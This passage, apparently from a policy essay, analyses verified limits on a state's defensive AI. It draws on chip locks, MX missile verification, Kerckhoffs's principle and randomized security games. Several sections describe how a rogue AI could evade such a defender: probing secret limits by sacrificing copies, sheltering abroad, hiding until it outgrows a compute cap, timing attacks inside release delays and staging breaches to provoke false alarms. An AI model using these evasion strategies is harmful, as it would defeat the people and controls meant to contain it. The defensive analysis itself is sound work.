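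To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. That doesn't help if A and B are the only approvers, because a majority of two is two. If one signature were enough, A could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in some of its data centres. With a third approver, B could not block an extension alone, but any two could outvote the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device holding each approver's key could number everything it signs, which would make a secret extension harder, but they leave the details to further research.

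Locks are meant to lengthen *L*, but they can also hurt the honest side. If B's defender is under the same kind of lock as A's and A finds a secret way around its own, B has to free its chips before it can respond in kind, which lengthens *R*.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of a race for advanced AI to examine this problem. They give the value 1 to keeping an agreement and 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. Let *U* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking it if

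*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 10%, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below about 74%. If *U* is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Quick detection keeps *q* near 50%, because the other state can join the race almost immediately, but a secret way round the locks raises *q*.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on checking alone would probably be more stable than one that also locks the chips. They would reconsider if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, which they thought implausible in April 2025. A's defender is a harder case because it could black out B's cities within hours without giving A a decisive advantage.

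In a war, A might replace the locked hardware. Aarne and Petrie don't know how to build a guarantee processor into a drone so that its owner couldn't swap in an unrestricted chip when fighting began. A defender in a data centre isn't tied to a particular machine, so A could run a copy of it on any suitable chips. Making unlocked chips from scratch would take long enough for others to react, but A might have kept some in storage.

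The real breakout time is therefore the shorter of the lock's delay and the time A needs to replace the chips. Suppose A has 1,000 unlocked chips in a warehouse and can install them in two days. B needs 49 hours' warning but now gets at most 48, even though the lock's countdown is 60 hours. If B doesn't see the chips leave the warehouse, it may get no warning.

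## Whether verified limits help a rogue AI

A 60-hour countdown gives State B time to prepare, but it also lets a rogue AI know how long it has before State A can release the full defender. Other limits have the same drawback. If A promises that its defender will never act abroad, B has less to fear, but the rogue learns that its servers would be safer outside A's borders. If A caps the defender at 1,000 agents, the rogue can work out how many simultaneous attacks would overwhelm it.

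A pessimist could conclude that any limit plain enough for B to confirm is plain enough for a rogue to get around. A would then have to choose between reassuring B and stopping the rogue. This argument needs four premises:

- B can confirm only limits that are exact and simple.
- The rogue will learn what the limits are.
- The rogue can do serious harm where the limits keep the defender from acting.
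- No other defence covers that gap.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true of the same limit and the same rogue. Each has important exceptions, so the argument fails as a general rule. It still succeeds in a few situations, which are unfortunately among those where A would most want a defender.

### The cost of a limit and the cost of revealing it

Constraint cost is the defensive performance A loses because a limit binds, whether or not anyone knows about the limit. Exposure cost, the only one of the two that comes from disclosure, is the further performance A loses because an attacker knows what the limit is.

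Suppose the rogue makes 100 attempts to break into hospitals in A. These invented figures show how many the defender would stop.

| A's defender | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90 |
| Subtle limit, unknown to the rogue | 80 |
| Simple limit, unknown to the rogue | 70 |
| Simple limit, known to the rogue | 55 |

The simple limit has a constraint cost of 20 and an exposure cost of 15. Perfect secrecy would remove A's exposure cost, but A could remove the constraint cost only by loosening the limit.

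The need for verification still accounts for some of the 20. A might have preferred a subtle rule, such as "disable a foreign server only if it is attacking a hospital and nobody can reach its owner". But B could hardly check whether A had tried to reach the owner, so the two states settle for "never act on a foreign server", a cruder rule that lets ten more attacks through. The need for verification therefore accounts for 25 of the 35 attacks that the known, simple limit lets through. Accepting even the subtle limit would have let the other ten through.

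### Counting missiles without showing where they are

B may need to know much less than the rogue wants to know. The United States once designed a weapon system on this principle. In 1979 President Carter's administration decided to hide 200 MX missiles, each carrying ten nuclear warheads, among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would share a cluster of 23 shelters with 22 decoys, and a large truck would move the missile and decoys among them. To be sure of hitting all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to aim at all 4,600 shelters.

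The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to be able to confirm that there were only 200 missiles, as the unratified SALT II treaty required. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how this would have worked:

1. Workers would assemble the missiles in a separate area, in view of Soviet satellites.
2. Special vehicles would carry the missiles to their clusters along a dedicated road.
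3. A barrier would close off each cluster, and nobody could remove it to bring in another missile without leaving a visible trace.
4. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and open two view ports in the roof of every shelter, so that satellites could look inside.

If the truck reshuffled the cluster after the ports closed, the satellite pictures would confirm the total number of missiles but would not show anyone where to aim. The Air Force estimated that the extra verification features, including the barriers and view ports, would cost about $1 billion. GAO thought some of these features were unnecessary, especially the view ports, because watching the assembly area should already prevent the United States from secretly adding missiles.

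A could try something similar with its defender. B needs to know how many agents A is running and that none of them acts abroad, so A could let B verify both while keeping secret which of its networks the agents are guarding at any moment. B doesn't need that information, and it is what a rogue planning an attack would most like to know. This is a good answer to the worry that simple limits give everything away, but A still can't hide the rule against acting abroad from the rogue, because everyone can read it in the agreement.

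Hiding the placement may also be harder than it sounds. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), compared hiding the missiles to inventing a new technology. The decoys had to match the missiles in dozens of ways that a sensor might pick up, including their effect on a metal detector. OTA warned that doubts about the concealment might remain even after successful tests. If the Soviet Union had found a way to tell missiles from decoys by satellite, it could have attacked all the missiles fairly easily.

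The same study's chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* notes that a country with thousands of empty shelters could quickly fill them with missiles from storage. B would see the same problem in A's civilian data centres, since A could load the defender onto them overnight. The Soviet Union also argued that every shelter counted as a launcher. The United States replied that a shelter could not fire a missile without separate launch equipment.

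Negotiators never found a way to count missiles on surface ships adequately while keeping the ships safe enough. The United States could have given the ships distinctive features or confined them to agreed waters, but either step would have helped the Soviet Union find and follow them. The shelters avoided this problem because Soviet satellites could count the missiles at the assembly area before the United States hid them. Likewise, A would want B to do its counting at the data centre rather than in the hospitals that the agents protect.

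President Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October 1981, before construction began, so the scheme never had a real test. He argued that however many shelters the United States built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply" (Reagan 1981), an objection unrelated to verification. Figures OTA had published the month before partly supported him. OTA assumed that by 1990 the Soviet Union might have 7,000 warheads to aim at the shelters, each with an 85% chance of destroying its target. For 100 missiles to survive such an attack, the United States would have needed about 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters. On the same assumptions, only about 17 of the original 200 missiles would have survived.

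Reporters suspected that politics had played a part, since the plan was Carter's and both the Mormon Church and Reagan's friend Senator Paul Laxalt opposed it. Reagan denied this and cited the Townes Panel, which the Defense Department had set up to study the question. But he put the first missiles in existing silos, and one reporter pointed out that the Soviet Union presumably already knew where those were. Vulnerability was a sound objection to the shelters, but it probably wasn't Reagan's only reason for rejecting them.

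### What Kerckhoffs's principle implies

A would find it very difficult to keep the limits secret from the rogue, because B's government, the inspectors and the engineers on both sides would all have to know them. Generous and colleagues point out that developers already train AI on methods for detecting malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A rogue might therefore know a good deal about the defender before it escaped.

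A rogue AI could also discover a secret limit by experiment. Suppose the defender can act in eight of ten countries, and the rogue doesn't know which eight. It puts one copy of itself on a server in each country. Once the defender has shut down eight copies, the rogue knows which two countries are safe, and it can replace the copies it lost. An attacker with the resources to probe a secret limit will soon discover it if it never changes, so publishing the limit mostly saves the rogue some time.

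Security engineers usually think about this using a principle from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Armies lose equipment and soldiers talk, so the design will eventually get out. An army can issue a new key in minutes, while designing and distributing a new cipher may take years.

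By Kerckhoffs's principle, A should design its defender on the assumption that the rogue AI has read the agreement. If the defence would fail once the rogue learned that the defender couldn't operate abroad, it was already a bad defence before A signed the agreement. Some of the harm that seems to come from revealing the limits is therefore harm that A should have expected anyway.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not imply that disclosure is harmless. Someone who knows how a good cipher works still has to guess the key from an astronomical number of possibilities, but a rogue that knows the defender can't enter B doesn't have to guess anything. To benefit from the principle, A needs the equivalent of a key, a small secret that A can change often and that keeps the rogue uncertain even when the rogue knows all the rules. The hidden placement of the agents could be that secret.

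### What a rogue needs and who else can stop it

Even a rogue AI that knows every limit needs chips to run on. One copy of the 200-gigabyte model in the earlier examples needs at least three H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Somebody owns those chips and pays for their electricity. The rogue also needs money or stolen accounts to get more chips, and passwords or software flaws to break into its targets. If any of these are in A, the defender can isolate the machines or cancel the passwords without breaking its limits.

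A rogue AI that keeps all its chips abroad still has to reach into A to hurt A, and the defender can block its attacks there. Because the defender can't shut the rogue down, A will have to keep blocking them, which is expensive and may eventually fail.

The longer the rogue needs to prepare, the more warning A gets. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, notes that sophisticated cyberattacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. He thinks this helps explain why they played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. While a rogue scans networks and collects passwords, the defender has many chances to notice it. But Withers thinks future AI systems could carry out an entire attack at machine speed, which would remove most of those chances. He adds that an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage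 has less to lose when its AI makes mistakes. The rogue has this advantage over A's defender, which has to keep the hospital running while it removes an intruder.

B can also run its own defender. A rogue AI that flees from A to B then meets a second defender, and A's promise to keep its defender at home only determines which of the two has to act. A could send B the address of the rogue's server and let B shut it down, much as France shared its PlugX clean-up with other governments.

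The limits also apply only to the defensive AI, so A's police can still telephone their foreign counterparts and its internet companies can still block traffic. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing dedicated teams and positioning resources in advance, in case a malicious AI escapes human control. People would be much too slow to stop an intruder that moves within eight minutes, but they could help against a rogue that spends months on the same foreign servers.

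This cover will have gaps. Some countries can't afford a defender, and B may see no reason to hurry if the rogue on its territory harms only A. B's defender would also alarm A, for the same reasons that A's defender alarmed B. Damage can also spread from one country to another, so A depends on the defences of countries that it has promised not to enter. The NotPetya malware of 2017 first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and, according to Withers, did more than $10 billion of damage.

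### A game with two targets

Game theorists can use a security game to show what the rogue gains from different kinds of knowledge. In this game, the defender first commits to a way of protecting its targets, and the attacker observes that commitment before choosing which target to attack.

Suppose A has two sectors to protect, hospitals worth 3 and tax offices worth 1, and its defender can cover only one at a time. A real defender might have this problem because, according to Withers, the most capable AI systems increasingly need a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may not be able to afford them on every network, while an attacker only has to afford them against one.

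If A always covers the hospitals, the rogue attacks the tax offices and A loses 1. If A always covers the tax offices, it loses 3. But A can also choose at random each day and cover the hospitals with probability *p*. An attack on the hospitals then costs A an average of 3(1 − *p*), because it succeeds only when the defender is elsewhere. An attack on the tax offices costs an average of *p*. As *p* rises, the hospitals become safer and the tax offices less safe, so A does best where the two losses are equal:

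3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.75

A now loses 0.75 on average, a quarter less than with the best fixed choice. A can publish the odds without increasing this loss, because with these odds both targets are equally attractive to the rogue. Even a rogue that knew nothing and tossed a coin would gain 0.75. If A always covered the hospitals, however, disclosing that choice would raise its average loss from 0.5 against a coin-tossing rogue to 1 against an informed one.

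If the rogue can see where the defender is each day, however, it attacks whichever sector is undefended. It gains 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, for an average of 1.5 a day.

| A's average loss | Rogue knows only the odds | Rogue sees the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Always cover the hospitals | 1 | 1 |
| Cover the hospitals with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Random cover can be worse than a fixed placement if the rogue learns where the cover is. If the rogue sees the placement on a fraction *q* of days, A loses 0.75(1 + *q*) on average, compared with 1 if it always guards the hospitals. Random cover is therefore better only if *q* is below one third, meaning that A keeps its placement secret on more than two days in three.

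A leak of this kind is quite likely, because an intruder already inside a network may notice the defender scanning it. A's best response is to change the placement faster than the rogue can finish an attack. Suppose an attack on the tax offices takes 12 hours, A draws a new placement every hour, and a single hour of cover is enough to catch the intruder. At the same odds, the chance that the tax offices go uncovered for all 12 hours is 0.75^12, or about 3%. Hourly draws would be of little use against an attack that takes eight minutes.

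Security forces have used such games outside the laboratory. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on these games to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted similar programs. The schedules favoured the most valuable targets but stayed hard to predict. In Boston, a team playing the attackers judged the Coast Guard's patrols more effective after the change. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because terrorist attacks are so rare that their absence from one airport or harbour proves very little. The programs also never faced an attacker that could copy itself.

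### Committing to a random schedule

If A hides its placement, B will wonder whether the agents were really guarding hospitals. A could commit itself to a random schedule in advance and let B audit it afterwards, using the same hashes as in attestation:

1. Each day A picks a long secret number and sends B its hash.
2. B replies with a random number of its own.
3. A's computers combine the two numbers to draw the placement for each hour of the day.
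4. A month later, A reveals its secret number. B checks it against the hash, recalculates the draws, and compares some of them with the recordings from its network taps.

As with the random numbers in the network gateway, neither state can steer the draw. Neither B nor a rogue that has broken into B's computers can work out the placement on the day. A's number has to be long, because otherwise the rogue could hash every possible number until it found the match. A uses a new number each day, so a thief who steals one learns only that day's placements.

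A month later, the old placements are almost useless to a rogue AI, because each draw is independent of the ones before it. The recordings are more sensitive, since they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. A could withhold the entry for a flaw until the flaw was patched. Because B already has the entry's hash, A still couldn't rewrite the entry in the meantime without B noticing once it was released.

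Delayed disclosure also helps A cheat. If A used its agents against B on the first of the month, the audit wouldn't reveal it for a month. In the timing condition, that whole delay counts as time B takes to notice. B can accept this for details that barely affect its safety, such as how A divides its agents between hospitals and tax offices. But B would want to know immediately if a command crossed the border, so A can't use delay to hide the border rule from the rogue AI.

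### Where the argument holds

The pessimist is right about a rogue that keeps its servers on territory closed to A's defender, if the government there can't or won't act. Random placement inside A doesn't prevent this, because the rogue only needs to know where the border is. It can take its time preparing, and it can start another attack each time A blocks one. Most of the damage comes from the limit itself rather than its disclosure, since the rogue could have found the safe countries by losing a few copies. A can reduce that damage only by getting permission to act there or by helping the local government act.

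A rogue may also outgrow a capped defender. Suppose the rogue in the game gains enough chips to attack both sectors at once. It no longer needs to know where the defender is, because one of its attacks will always be unopposed. A loses 1 if it always covers the hospitals and 1.5 if it chooses at random, the same as if the rogue could see the placement. Reagan made the same objection to the shelters, about warheads rather than chips. If the two states keep lowering A's cap to offset better software, the problem gets worse, because the rogue gets the same software but isn't subject to the cap.

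Disclosing the computing cap helps a rogue AI, which can then stay quiet until it has enough chips to overwhelm the defender. If it had to guess the cap, it might attack too early and fail, or wait so long that somebody found it. A and B could agree to raise the cap if they saw a rogue growing, but a rogue that knew about this rule would have even more reason to hide.

Waiting periods create a similar opening. If the rogue knows that A can't release the full defender for 60 hours, it can plan to finish before then. A could randomize the delay, but B needs at least 49 hours' warning in the example, so the rogue could always count on having that long. B could sign an early release, so a clever rogue would attack when the two governments were already quarrelling and B was less likely to sign.

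The rogue might even try to make A ask for a release. It could stage an emergency so that B sees A trying to unlock the powers B fears most and concludes that A has invented a pretext. The rogue could create genuine evidence of an attack by breaking into a small hospital in A. Patell and Guest suggest that an authenticated signal may be harder to forge than to jam, but that would offer some protection only if the rogue had to fake the evidence. B might retaliate if A released the defender. If A held back, the rogue could try again, and after five false alarms B's officials would probably take longer to sign the sixth request.

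A and B could try to agree on a trigger that is harder to set off, such as simultaneous attacks on several power stations. Patell and Guest warn that each state has a reason to argue for conditions that it privately knows how to fake. The agreed trigger may therefore contain a weakness that one side left on purpose, and the rogue AI might find it too.
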